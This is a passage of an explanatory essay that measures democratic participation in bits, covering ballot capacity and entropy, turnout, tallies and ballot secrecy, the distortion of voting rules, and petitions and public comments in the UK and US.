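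Some people vote mainly to express themselves. Someone in a safe state may want to add to her side's margin, much as a fan cheers for a team that is already winning. This helps explain why millions of people vote even though a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election. These voters have less reason to check whether they have chosen well, since they can enjoy supporting a candidate without knowing much about his policies.

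A citizens' assembly instead concentrates attention in a small group. The organisers choose members of the public at random, often pay them, and give them time to hear evidence and discuss a question before making a recommendation. This changes both sides of Downs's calculation, because payment compensates members for the time they spend learning and the smaller group gives each of them a better chance of affecting the result. By Ord's formula, a member of a 100-person assembly whose weaker side has a 25 per cent chance of winning has at least about a 1 in 200 chance of deciding the vote. If the council follows the assembly's advice half the time, that falls to 1 in 400, still 50 times the minimum for a voter in the town's levy election.

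Fifty hours of study by each of 100 members takes 5,000 hours in total, the same as half an hour from each of the town's 10,000 voters. Each member can learn far more about the levy in 50 hours than a neighbour could in half an hour. But the other 9,900 voters contribute no information through the assembly, and their views may differ from those of the sample. If the town is evenly split, a random group of 100 can be 10 percentage points off in either direction before anyone has heard any evidence.

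## Counting the bits on a ballot

A ballot limits how much of her opinion a voter can pass on, however carefully she has studied the candidates. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes voting as "3 bits every 4 years".

The 3 is the capacity of a choice among eight candidates, and Tang adds that the voter then has to wait four years to send any more. Four years last about 126 million seconds, so each voter's bandwidth is

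3 bits ÷ 126,000,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ bits per second

or one bit every 16 months.

Tang describes democracy as a communication technology with a bandwidth and a latency, and finds voting poor on both. With elections every four years, a voter who changes her mind waits two years on average to vote again. Tang thinks this is far too slow for a pandemic or a wave of AI-generated scams, when a government needs daily or even hourly information. An annual yes/no vote, like the town's school levy, can carry 1 bit a year instead of 0.75 and happens four times as often. Taiwan's online consultations, which Tang says run in rounds of a week to 60 days, are partly an attempt to shorten the wait.

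### Different kinds of ballot

A ballot can carry more than 3 bits if it includes more questions or lets voters say more about the same eight candidates. Most of the counts in this table come from *Space of possible elections*, an article on Electowiki, a wiki about voting methods. Each capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the count.

| Ballot | Ways to fill it in | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
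| Choose one of eight candidates | 8 | 3 |
| Answer five yes/no referendum questions | 32 | 5 |
| Choose one of eight party lists and, optionally, one of its ten candidates | 88 | 6.5 |
| Approve any number of the eight candidates | 256 | 8 |
| Rank all eight candidates | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| Rank as many of the eight as you like | 109,600 | 16.7 |
| Rank all eight, with ties allowed | 545,835 | 19.1 |
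| Score each of the eight from 0 to 5 | 1,679,616 | 20.7 |
| Score each of the eight from 0 to 10 | 214,358,881 | 27.7 |

With eight candidates, approval voting has a capacity of 8 bits because the voter answers a separate yes/no question about each one. A voter who ranks all eight has eight options for first place, seven for second and so on, which gives 40,320 possible rankings and a capacity of 15.3 bits. A computer that stored each candidate's rank separately would use 3 binary digits for each, or 24 in total. The capacity is lower because no two candidates can share a rank.

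A voter who ranks seven of the eight candidates has also shown who comes last, so her ballot means the same as one that ranks all eight. Counting each such pair as one reduces the number of possible ballots from 109,600 to 69,280, and the capacity from 16.7 bits to 16.1.

The third row is an open party list. Votes for lists determine how many seats each list wins, and voters' preferences among candidates help determine who fills them. *Entropic Spatial Auto-correlation of Voter Uncertainty and Voter Transitions in Parliamentary Elections* (El Deeb, 2023) describes the version used in Lebanon.

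American ballots are often much longer than Tang's example. In *Cast vote records*, Kuriwaki, Reece and colleagues (2024) compiled anonymous records of ballots from 42.7 million voters in the 2020 US election. In Maricopa County, Arizona, each ballot had around 60 contests. With two options in each, a ballot could carry about 60 bits, about twenty times Tang's figure.

Whether the extra bits lead to better choices is a separate question, and so is how few bits a voting rule needs. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) studies the second question for one common ranked system.

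### How much of the capacity voters use

Capacity treats every option as equally likely, but voters usually favour some options over others. Suppose three candidates are on the ballot and the council expects them to receive 50, 48 and 2 per cent of the vote. The capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The entropy is

0.50 × 1 + 0.48 × 1.06 + 0.02 × 5.64 = 1.12 bits

A vote for the third candidate is very informative, at 5.64 bits, but so few people cast one that it adds little to the average. The vote in the 2024 US presidential election split almost the same way. According to Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump’s Victory in 2024*, Donald Trump won 49.8 per cent of the vote and Kamala Harris 48.3 per cent, which also gives an average of 1.12 bits.

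When an election has several large parties, each vote carries closer to the maximum possible information. *How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions* (2018), a paper on protecting survey respondents' privacy, lists the 2014 Swedish results for nine parties and a group of others. The Social Democrats had 31 per cent and the smallest of the nine 3 per cent. The entropy of these results is 2.8 bits out of a possible 3.3. Sweden elects its parliament every four years, so Tang's slogan is nearly right there even after this correction.

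These calculations assume that the receiver knows only the overall vote shares. Someone who also knows how a person voted last time can predict their next vote much better. Pew Research Center found that 85 per cent of Trump's 2020 voters chose him again in 2024, while 3 per cent switched to Harris and 11 per cent didn't vote. Of Joe Biden's 2020 voters, 79 per cent chose Harris, 5 per cent switched to Trump and 15 per cent didn't vote. Among those who voted for a main candidate both times, about 3.4 per cent of the Trump voters and 6 per cent of the Biden voters changed sides. To someone who knew their 2020 votes, each 2024 vote therefore carried about 0.21 bits for the Trump group and 0.33 bits for the Biden group.

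If we count not voting as another possible message, the figures rise to about 0.77 bits for a former Trump voter and 0.96 for a former Biden voter. Nearly two-thirds of this information concerns whether the person votes. An observer who knew everyone's past votes would therefore have been uncertain mainly about who would vote in 2024.

A government isn't supposed to know how each person voted in earlier elections, because the ballot is secret. American parties can approximate that knowledge with lists of registered supporters. The same ballot can therefore carry over 1 bit of information for an official who knows only the national result and a quarter of a bit for a well-informed campaign.

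### What turnout adds

In 2024, 64 per cent of eligible Americans voted, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Learning whether an eligible American voted gives 0.94 bits on average. The choice of candidate gives another 1.12 bits, but only for the 64 per cent who voted, so it adds 0.71 bits per eligible American. The total is about 1.66 bits, and more than half of it comes from turnout.

Borghesi, Chiche and Nadal (2012), in *Between order and disorder*, calculated this kind of entropy for 76 elections in 11 countries without compulsory voting. They divided registered voters into those who abstained, those who cast a blank or invalid ballot, and those who cast a valid vote. They ignored which candidate people chose. With three categories, the entropy is at most 1.58 bits.

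In the French mayoral elections of 2001 and 2008, entropy was low in villages, where nearly everyone voted. Borghesi and his colleagues suggest that villagers vote partly because their neighbours would notice if they didn't. Entropy rose with town size up to 3,500 inhabitants, then levelled off at slightly more than 1 bit.

The voting rules also changed at 3,500 inhabitants. In smaller places, voters could combine candidates from rival lists or add the names of people who weren't standing. Suppose a village has two lists of 15 candidates for 15 council seats. A ballot has a capacity of 1 bit if the voter must choose one whole list, and about 27 bits if the voter can pick any 15 of the 30 names. Villagers could therefore express far more on a ballot than city-dwellers could, although their decision to vote carried less information.

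In recent elections, the entropy in the largest towns was also close to 1 bit in most of the countries. Some of this regularity is arithmetic, because entropy hardly changes near an even split. With no blank or invalid papers, a turnout of 60 per cent gives 0.97 bits and a turnout of 50 per cent gives 1. Borghesi and his co-authors tested this explanation by randomly swapping the shares of blank and invalid papers between places. The results became more spread out, which suggests that abstention and blank voting are linked in a way that arithmetic alone doesn't explain.

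Turnout entropy doesn't show whether turnout was high or low. In the large towns, it was 0.73 bits for both the 2002 Austrian parliamentary election, in which about 17 per cent abstained, and the 2009 European Parliament election in Romania, in which about 81 per cent abstained.

Abstentions are also hard to interpret. Someone may stay at home because she is content, ill, busy or disgusted with every candidate, and the record is the same. A dissatisfied voter can at least send a distinct message by casting a blank ballot if officials count blank ballots separately from spoiled ones, as they do in Spain and Switzerland. When the two are counted together, the total doesn't show which ballots were protests and which were mistakes.

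### From ballots to a winner

Suppose a million people vote on a yes/no question, each equally likely to choose either side and independent of the others. Their ballots contain a million bits in total.

The published tally carries about 11 bits. If a million voters behave like tosses of a fair coin, the number of yes votes will be within 1,000 of 500,000 about 95 per cent of the time. The receiver therefore learns which of roughly 2,000 plausible totals occurred, and log₂ 2,000 is about 11. If the receiver had no idea of the odds and thought every total from zero to a million equally likely, the tally would carry 20 bits. The name of the winning side carries at most 1 bit.

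The tally in a real election carries between 11 and 20 bits. A forecaster might expect 50 per cent to vote yes, with a typical error of 2 percentage points, or 20,000 votes. If her errors follow a bell curve, the tally gives her about 16 bits. That is more than she would get if the votes were independent coin tosses, even though the ballots themselves contain less information when voters move together. Independent choices mostly cancel out in the total, while a swing shared by many voters is easy to see.

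More voters add very little information to the tally. A tally of ten million votes carries only 3.3 more bits than a tally of one million if the odds are unknown, and 1.7 more if the odds are known to be even.

With Tang's eight candidates, a million ballots have a capacity of 3 million bits. The eight totals can carry about 127 bits, and the winner's name can carry 3, the same as a single ballot. The other bits are still useful, because finding the winner requires counting all the ballots. But someone who learns only the winner's name can't tell how close the result was, let alone what any one person wanted.

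### What local results and polls restore

Publishing results by precinct recovers some of this information. If the million voters are divided evenly among 1,000 precincts, each precinct's yes total carries about 6 bits at even odds. Together, the precinct totals carry about 6,000 bits, compared with 11 for the overall tally.

The 6,000 figure is based on the assumption that precincts vote independently, but El Deeb's study of Lebanon suggests that they don't. He calculated the entropy of the vote in each of 26 districts in the 2018 election and measured whether similar districts had similar values. On a scale where 0 means no pattern and 1 means strong clustering, neighbouring districts scored 0.47 and districts with the same religious majority scored 0.68. This is only indirect evidence about how well one district's vote predicts another's, because two districts can have the same entropy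 and support opposite parties.

When a ballot has several contests, publishing each anonymous ballot restores information that the totals lose about how voters combined their choices. Totals can show how many people voted for Trump and how many voted for Republican state legislators, but Kuriwaki and colleagues needed the individual records to find out how many did both. For a single yes/no question, publishing the ballots adds nothing to the tally, because the numbers of yes and no votes completely describe a shuffled pile of ballots.

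Polls can cover things that aren't on the ballot and reach people who didn't vote. KETR's *Trump still would have won in 2024* (2025) reports a Pew survey of almost 9,000 people in which non-voters said they would have preferred Trump to Harris by 44 to 40 per cent. In 2020, non-voters had preferred Biden to Trump by 46 to 35. Not voting is therefore a poor guide to which party someone supports, so a government that wants to know has to ask non-voters.

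A typical national poll has about 1,000 interviews and measures support for a proposal to within about 3 percentage points either way. That distinguishes roughly 16 levels of support, so each question gives about 4 bits. Fifty unrelated questions would give about 200 bits, ten times as many as the tally of a yes/no referendum. A government can commission a poll in any week, but officials can ignore the results, whereas an election normally decides who holds office.

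### What secrecy removes on purpose

Most of the information lost between the ballots and the tally is about who cast which vote. In the yes/no election with known even odds, it amounts to a million bits minus 11. Election officials remove it deliberately, because people who buy or coerce votes can't easily enforce their demands if they can't check how someone voted.

The computer scientists Hosp and Vora (2006) used Shannon's measures to describe this choice in *An Information-Theoretic Model of Voting Systems*. A first version of their model defined perfect privacy as revealing nothing about the votes. A fraudulent election in which Alice wins whatever people put on their ballots would meet this definition, but an accurate result would not, because it has to reveal something about the votes.

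In *An information-theoretic model of voting systems*, Hosp and Vora (2008) call an election perfectly private if everything else the system publishes adds nothing to what the tally reveals about individual votes. They measure privacy loss as the share of the uncertainty about votes remaining after the tally that this other information removes. Suppose a voting machine prints votes in order on a paper reel, and an official lists voters in order of arrival. Anyone with both can match every vote to a name, so the privacy loss is 100 per cent.

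Hosp and Vora measure accuracy as the mutual information between the true tally and the announced one, divided by the entropy of the true tally. An honest but careless hand count scores below 1, and averaging several counts raises the score. Voters also want evidence that officials followed the stated procedure, which usually means publishing more than the totals. They prove that, for the systems their model covers, perfect accuracy, privacy and verifiability can't all hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

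In practice, the conflict can be small. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) examines how many of Maricopa's 2.1 million voters would lose their privacy in at least one contest under different ways of reporting the 2020 results. The names of people who voted are usually public, so a vote is revealed if everyone in a reporting group made the same choice. If ten people in a precinct voted in person and all ten chose Trump, anyone can look up their names and know how they voted.

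Reporting by precinct would expose 19 people. The county's actual practice, which also separates postal votes from in-person votes, exposed 1,088, or 0.05 per cent. Releasing every anonymous ballot would expose 3,492, or 0.17 per cent. The risk falls quickly as groups get larger. In a race where 70 per cent of voters support the leader, the chance that a random group is unanimous is about 3 per cent for a group of 10 and about 0.04 per cent for a group of 22. Most of the exposed voters had cast unusual ballots, such as provisional ones, which put them in very small groups.

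Secrecy also helps the remaining bits reflect what voters want. If voters could prove how they had voted, some would sell their votes or give in to threats. The ballots would have the same capacity, but they would carry less information about the voters' preferences and more about the preferences of whoever paid or threatened them.

### Common errors in counting votes

Counting options that nobody chooses can inflate an estimate. If 24 joke candidates join a race of eight, the capacity rises from 3 bits to 5, but the entropy stays the same if none of them gets a vote. Tang avoids this by counting only the four "plausible" candidates in a mayoral race, which gives 2 bits however many names are on the ballot.

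The error is larger for complicated ballots. A million voters can use at most one in 214 of the possible ways to score eight candidates from 0 to 10, and Electowiki notes that real opinions are so strongly correlated that most possible ballots never appear. Suppose voters agree on how eight candidates line up from left to right, and on each side of her favourite, each voter prefers nearer candidates to farther ones. Only 128 of the 40,320 possible rankings fit this pattern, so a full ranking carries at most 7 bits instead of 15.3.

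Votes on the same ballot are correlated, so adding up their information as if they were independent is another common mistake. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) estimates that 5.9 per cent of American voters choose one party for president and the other for the House of Representatives, while 4 per cent abstain or choose a third party. For people who choose a main party in both races, the second vote adds about 0.33 bits once the first is known, not a full bit. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because checks against real ballots show that the statistical methods tend to underestimate ticket splitting.

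The most loyal voters are even more predictable. In the battleground states covered by Kuriwaki and colleagues, only 1.9 per cent of people who voted solidly Republican for Congress and the state legislature chose Biden in 2020, and 1.2 per cent of solid Democrats chose Trump. Given the rest of the ballot, their presidential votes carry about 0.14 and 0.09 bits respectively. If many of Maricopa's 60 contests divide voters along party lines, together they contain well under 60 bits. Local referendums may add more, since party is less likely to determine how people vote on them.

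People also confuse figures for one voter with figures for a whole election. In an eight-candidate race held every four years with a million voters, the ballots together can carry up to 3 million bits, or 0.024 bits per second. The winner's name can carry up to 3 bits, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ bits per second, the same as one person's ballot. Mistaking the voter's 3 bits for the electorate's 3 million would put an estimate out by a factor of a million.

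## How many bits a voting rule needs to choose well

A ballot for an eight-candidate race can carry from 3 bits to almost 28, depending on whether voters name a favourite, rank the candidates or score them. The extra bits are worth collecting only if they help the electorate choose better. In *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) studied the narrower question of how many bits it takes to find the winner under a given rule. Of the common rules they studied, naming one favourite needed the fewest. But a rule that needs few bits can still elect the wrong person, and later researchers have measured how bad that mistake can be.

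### Distortion

Suppose 100 voters choose between Alice, Bob and Carol. Each voter divides 100 points among the candidates according to how much good she thinks each would do her.

| Number of voters | Points for Alice | Points for Bob | Points for Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| 33 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 33 | 0 | 49 | 51 |
| Total points | 1,156 | 6,039 | 2,805 |

If each voter names one candidate, Alice wins with 34 votes. But her supporters hardly care who wins, and nobody else sees any value in her. Bob is worth 5.2 times as much to the electorate as she is.

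A voting rule's *distortion* is the highest value this ratio can reach, whatever the voters' values. When each voter names one of three candidates, the distortion is 5.5. With m candidates, it is 1 + m²/2, or 33 for eight candidates and 5,001 for a hundred. It grows this large because the winner can have only 1/m of the votes, from people who each give her 1/m of their points, while a rival gets slightly more than half of all the points. Researchers usually leave out constant multipliers and call this distortion "of order m²".

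Giving every voter the same 100 points stops people from gaining influence by claiming to care a great deal. It also gives someone whose livelihood depends on the result no more influence than someone with little at stake.

### What extra bits buy

In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues divide a voting rule into the question on the ballot and the method of counting the answers. They measure the burden of the question by the number of bits a ballot can carry, and look for the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee for a given number of bits per voter.

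Naming one of m options takes log₂ m bits. With fewer bits from each voter, a rule that leaves nothing to chance can't guarantee anything. Suppose there are eight candidates but only seven possible answers, and eight voters each give all their points to a different candidate. At least two of them, say Bob's supporter and Carol's, must give the same answer. If the whole electorate gives that answer, officials can't tell whether everyone wants Bob or everyone wants Carol, so they may elect someone who is worth nothing to any voter.

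Adding one bit to the log₂ m bits needed to name a favourite lowers the distortion from order m² to order m^1.5. With 100 options, that is a fall from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constant multipliers. Each voter uses the extra bit to report whether her favourite is worth more than 1/√m of her points, which is about 58 points when there are three candidates. Officials count her vote as 100 points if it is and 58 if it isn't. Alice then gets 1,972 points, Bob 3,300 and Carol 1,914, so Bob wins.

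The full scheme works like this:

1. The organisers choose a number t and divide the scale of possible values into brackets.
2. Each voter names her t favourite options.
3. For each of them, she says which bracket its value to her falls in.
4. Officials replace each bracket with its upper end and count the options she didn't name as zero.
5. They add up the results, and the option with the highest total wins.

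Suppose each voter sorts 100 options into eight brackets by value. The lowest bracket covers values close to zero, and the top of every other bracket is about 3.7 times its bottom. Choosing among eight brackets takes 3 bits, so the whole ballot takes 300 bits. Officials can overstate any value that matters by a factor of at most 3.7, so the distortion is at most about 3.8. For a larger number of options, m, about log₂ m brackets are enough to keep the distortion roughly constant. Each option then takes about log log m bits, and the whole ballot takes about m log log m bits.

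The table compares this with other ballots, again leaving out constant multipliers.

| What each voter reports | How officials pick the winner | Bits per voter | Guaranteed distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drawing lots | 0 | m |
| One favourite | Fixed rule | log m | m² |
| One favourite, and whether it is above the cut-off | Fixed rule | log m, plus 1 | m^1.5 |
| A full ranking | Fixed rule | m log m | m² |
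| A full ranking | Lottery weighted by the rankings | m log m | √m |
| A value bracket for every option | Fixed rule | m log log m | Constant |

A full ranking of 100 options carries 525 bits, but its guarantee is much weaker than the 300-bit ballot's because rankings leave out how strongly people feel. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) proves the limit for fixed rules with an example like the following.

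Voters in a town rank eight proposals. Six are each the first choice of a sixth of the voters, and the other two are a library and a pool. The library is the second choice of everyone who supports one of the first three proposals, and the pool is the second choice of everyone else. If the council picks the library or the pool, it may pick something nobody values. If it picks one of the other six, that proposal's supporters may be almost indifferent between all eight, while half the town values its second choice, the library or the pool, as much as its first. That second choice could then be worth 13 times as much to the town as the winner. Every fixed rule faces this problem, even though each voter's ranking supplies 15.3 bits.

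Lotteries reduce the risk by giving several options a chance. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, designed the first lottery with distortion of order √m, which earlier work had shown to be the best possible with rankings. Their method uses a representative set of options, so that the draw includes a highly ranked option for as many voters as possible.

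The bracket scheme is close to the best possible if everyone answers the same fixed question. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (2020), proved that guaranteeing a distortion of d with a fixed question takes about m/d bits per voter, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the organisers instead choose one question at random for everyone, about m/d³ bits per voter are enough.

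The proof for fixed questions uses an older problem in which several people each hold a list of names and have to find out whether any name appears on many of the lists. Computer scientists already knew that this takes a lot of communication. If each list becomes a bloc of voters who value the names on it equally, a voting rule with low distortion has to favour a widely shared name whenever there is one. Such a rule could therefore help solve the older problem, so it can't need much less communication than that problem does.

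These limits don't apply if different voters can answer different questions. Caragiannis and Procaccia showed in 2011 that log₂ m bits per voter can then achieve constant distortion. For example, each ballot paper could have a random number on it, which the voter uses to pick a name, with each candidate's probability equal to the share of her points that candidate gets. One of Alice's supporters would then name Alice only 34 per cent of the time. On average, the 100 voters would cast 12 votes for Alice, 60 for Bob and 28 for Carol, in proportion to the points. Bob would almost certainly win, although each ballot can carry only 1.58 bits. A large electorate can therefore make up for a short ballot, but only if people are willing to vote against their favourite when the random number picks another name.

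### When voters prefer whatever is nearest

The guarantees are much better if voters and options have positions, such as places in a town or points on a political spectrum, and everyone prefers the nearest option. Distortion is then the total distance from the voters to the winner, divided by their total distance to the best option.

Suppose a town has two possible sites for a library, North and South, a mile apart. Of 100 voters, 50 live next to South and 50 live almost exactly halfway between the sites but slightly nearer North. The vote is tied, so the council may choose North. The voters then travel about 75 miles in total, three times the 25 they would have travelled to South. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3.

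Several rules do guarantee 3, and one of the simplest is Plurality Veto. Each candidate starts with one point for every first-choice vote. The voters then take turns removing a point from whichever remaining candidate they like least, and the last candidate to run out of points wins.

The proof of the guarantee pairs each voter with a partner, the person whose first-choice vote supplied the point she removed. The winner still had points at that moment, so the voter is at least as close to the winner as to her partner's favourite. Her distance to that favourite is at most her distance to the best candidate, plus her partner's distance to the best candidate, plus her partner's distance to the favourite. The partner is at least as close to the favourite as to the best candidate, so the voter's distance to the winner is at most her own distance to the best candidate plus twice her partner's.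 Everyone is a partner exactly once, so the total distance to the winner is at most three times the total for the best candidate.

With eight candidates, each voter names two, which takes 6 bits instead of the 15.3 needed for a ranking. But voters have to wait for one another, so a town of 10,000 would need about 10,000 rounds. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) reduces the number of rounds by running many small contests at once, then holding contests among the winners. With 100 candidates, three rounds guarantee a distortion of at most 5, and each voter sends about 50 bits, compared with 525 for a full ranking.

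A single round with short ballots does much worse. In *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, David Kempe proves that if every voter uses the same code to send b bits about her ranking, a fixed rule has a distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. With 100 candidates and 7 bits, just enough to name one candidate, the bound is 27. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* gives a similar limit for ballots of questions such as "do you prefer Alice to Bob?". With t questions per voter, the distortion is of order m/t, even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

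### Asking a few voters at random

The council could instead pick one voter at random and adopt her favourite. Kempe notes in a review of such methods that the expected distortion is slightly below 3. In the library example, each site would have an even chance, so the average total distance would be 50 miles, twice the best possible.

With eight options, one voter's 3 bits therefore give the same guarantee on average as the best fixed rule can get from everyone's rankings, which would take 153,000 bits in a town of 10,000. Using everyone's rankings can also improve a lottery, but only slightly. According to Chen and colleagues, the best lottery found so far has an expected distortion of about 2.14, and no lottery can get below 2.11.

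the best known lottery has an expected distortion of about 2.14, and no lottery can get below 2.11.

A voting rule that does well on average can still carry a serious risk. If 1 per cent of voters support a candidate whom everyone else ranks last, letting one randomly chosen voter decide gives that candidate a 1 per cent chance of winning. Random Referee cuts this chance to about 3 in 10,000 by having two random voters each nominate their favourite and a third choose between them. Even so, Kempe notes that most organisations avoid lotteries for important decisions.

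A fixed rule needs information from far more people. Chen and colleagues prove that it needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total from n voters to guarantee a distortion of α, where α is at least 3, however many rounds there are. For a town of 10,000 voters, this is at least 5,000 bits for a distortion of 3 and 2,000 bits for a distortion of 9.

Suppose two candidates are two miles apart and a fixed rule picks the winner using answers from only 2,000 of the 10,000 voters. Those 2,000 may all be about halfway between the candidates, while the other 8,000 are right beside the loser. The voters' total distance is then about 18,000 miles to the winner and 2,000 to the loser. A random sample largely avoids this problem because the people left out will usually resemble the people asked.

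### Marking strong preferences

Voters can also show the strength of their preferences in a ranking. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, study ballots on which a voter marks the gap between two neighbouring options if she much prefers the higher one. These marks add 1 bit per gap, so a ranking of ten options goes from 21.8 bits to 30.8.

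Suppose voters have to mark a gap whenever their nearest option is at most half as far away as the next one. In the library example, the people living beside South would mark a gap and the people in the middle wouldn't, so the council would know to choose South. If marking is voluntary, a missing mark may only mean the voter didn't bother, and the guarantee stays at 3.

Compulsory marks don't always help much either. With this cut-off, no fixed rule can guarantee a distortion below 2 for two options or 2.88 for ten. The improvement is larger when voters have a strong preference near the top of their rankings, which Abbaszadeh and his co-authors think is common in real elections. With ten options, ignoring the marks can make the distortion at least 2.8 times as high in some elections, even when marking is voluntary.

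### How far to trust the guarantees

Distortion measures how badly a voting rule can do with the worst possible electorate, which may be nothing like a real one. With eight candidates, drawing lots has a distortion of at most 8, while letting everyone name a favourite has a distortion of 33. This comparison is a poor reason to replace elections with lots, because distortion gives great weight to cases in which the winner's supporters barely care and almost everyone else cares a lot. Although a low distortion is reassuring, a high one doesn't show that a rule usually chooses badly.

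The guarantees for value brackets also depend on honest answers. In the first example, Alice's supporters could all claim to feel strongly about her. She would then beat Bob by 3,400 points to 3,300, and the extra bit would have achieved nothing. Some lotteries give voters no reason to lie, but Ebadian and colleagues report that the distortion of these lotteries is at least of order √(m log m). This is only slightly worse than the best lottery based on honest rankings, but much worse than the constant distortion possible with honest value brackets.

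Voters may not know how much they value each option. Kempe thinks it reasonable to expect numerical values from software agents that vote on economic questions, but much less so from people choosing between politicians. Rules that use only rankings avoid this difficulty.

A short answer can also take a lot of work. Someone who names her favourite of 100 proposals sends fewer than 7 bits, but she may have to study all 100 first. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff call the number of bits an "extremely crude measure" of mental effort. *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* warns that ballots designed to save bits can be unintuitive and hard to answer. Since voters have limited attention, a longer ballot with familiar questions may be better.

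All these results also take the list of options as given. If the council leaves the option of repairing the old library off the ballot, voters can't choose it, however many bits they send.

### Pooling what voters know

Voters sometimes want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. In the earlier example, 10,000 people who each had a 51 per cent chance of being right almost always picked the better of two options by majority vote. In *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives*, Chierichetti and Kleinberg (2011) asked whether voting still works when there are more options and each voter names only one.

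Chierichetti and Kleinberg describe an experimenter who has several urns, each with a different mix of red and blue marbles, and places one on a table. Each voter privately draws a marble, puts it back and votes on which urn is on the table. They prove that, with enough voters, there is always a strategy that makes the correct urn very likely to get the most votes.

The strategy requires voters to hedge. Suppose one urn is all red, one is all blue and one is half and half. If everyone votes for the urn that matches their marble, the mixed urn never gets a vote. If each voter instead picks the matching urn 60 per cent of the time and the mixed urn 40 per cent, the red urn wins by about 60 per cent to 40 when it is on the table. When the mixed urn is on the table, it wins with about 40 per cent of the votes, and the others get about 30 per cent each.

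With few options, the number of voters needed is within a constant factor of the number of marbles a single observer would have to see. With many options, it becomes much larger. If there are m urns, and ε is the smallest difference between any two in their share of blue marbles, the number of voters needed for a given reliability can grow as m³/ε². When the urns are evenly spaced, doubling their number takes about 32 times as many voters, because the correct urn leads its neighbours by a very small margin.

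If voters can divide their vote among several urns, the number of voters needed grows only as 1/ε², so doubling the number of urns requires about four times as many voters. This is as efficient as a single observer, up to a constant factor. But both methods assume that voters know what is in every urn and follow a precise strategy, which few real electorates could do.

The extra voters are needed because voters have to express what they saw as the name of an urn. The ballot is large enough, since a marble gives each voter at most 1 bit of information and a ballot with eleven urns has a capacity of 3.5 bits. If voters reported the colour of the marble instead, the ballot's capacity would fall to 1 bit, but the organisers could identify the urn with far fewer voters.

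## Counting petitions, consultations and public comments

Every voter in an election gets the same ballot, but petitions, consultation responses and public comments reach officials only if someone decides to send them. An estimate of how much information these submissions carry therefore has to cover the many people who send nothing as well as the few who do.

### What a signature carries

Suppose 0.2 per cent of the people who could sign a petition do so. Each signature is a 1 in 500 event and carries log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. One person's silence carries only 0.003 bits, because it was almost certain. The average is

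0.002 × 9 + 0.998 × 0.003 ≈ 0.02 bits per eligible person

The 9 bits show how surprising one signature is, and the 0.02 bits show how much the channel carries.

A British petition to rejoin the European Union had 136,650 signatures when it closed in April 2025, according to the UK Parliament. That is about 0.2 per cent of the country's 69 million people. A complete list of who had and hadn't signed would contain about 1.4 million bits, while the number of signatures alone can carry at most 26 bits.

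Most of the information in a signature is about whether someone came across the petition and took the trouble to sign, rather than about their opinion. Suppose half the public supports a proposal, one supporter in 250 signs the petition for it, and no opponents do. A signature then carries 1 bit about whether the signer is in favour. The absence of a signature carries almost no information, since the person could be an opponent or a supporter who never heard of the petition. The average is 0.002 bits about opinion per person, a tenth of the earlier figure.

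### Ten thousand copies of one letter

Campaign groups often write a letter and ask their supporters to send it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on American AI policy, found 2,024 of these form comments, averaging 184 words, among the short submissions it excluded. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, a 184-word letter contains about 920 bits.

An official who has read one of 10,000 copies of a letter can predict every word of the others. Together the copies carry about 920 bits for the text plus at most 13 for the number of people who sent it, compared with the 9.2 million bits that counting each copy separately would give. The number can still matter because it shows that the letter had many supporters. A sender who adds a sentence about her own asthma also gives the official something new to read.

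### Petitions to the UK Parliament

The British government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those that reach 100,000 for debate. In April 2026, the UK Parliament's *Petitions* page listed 282 petitions with a reply and 20 waiting for one, so about 300 had passed the lower threshold. Parliament had debated 52 petitions and left one undebated, and another 16 were waiting for a debate. Parliament had listed 122 replies in July 2025, so the government answered about four petitions a week between then and April 2026.

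The number of petitions submitted is less clear. The UK Parliament's online data contained 619 pages of petitions in August 2026. At 25 to 50 petitions a page, that would be between 15,000 and 31,000 petitions, of which 1 or 2 per cent reached 10,000 signatures.

The same data give the latency for the five largest petitions:

| Petition | Signatures | Days from 10,000 signatures to reply | Days from 100,000 signatures to debate |
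|---|---|---|---|
| Call a general election (2024) | 3,084,713 | 13 | 44 |
| Do not introduce digital ID cards | 2,984,191 | 29 | 77 |
| Call an immediate general election (2025) | 1,059,229 | 26 | 159 |
| Introduce offshore detention and mass deportation | 720,772 | 128 | 301 |
| Repeal the Online Safety Act | 550,136 | 13 | 143 |

The government declined all five requests in its replies. It sent the two election petitions the same text, eight months apart.

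The Hansard Society's podcast *Parliament Matters* describes an early petition on brain tumour research as a breakthrough, but there appears to be no official count of petitions that changed a decision. Such a count would be hard to make. When teachers petitioned against scrapping a limit on their working hours, the government replied that it had never proposed to remove it. The limit stayed, but that doesn't show that the petition was the reason.

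### Comments on American rules

An American federal agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them before it decides. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of the comments.

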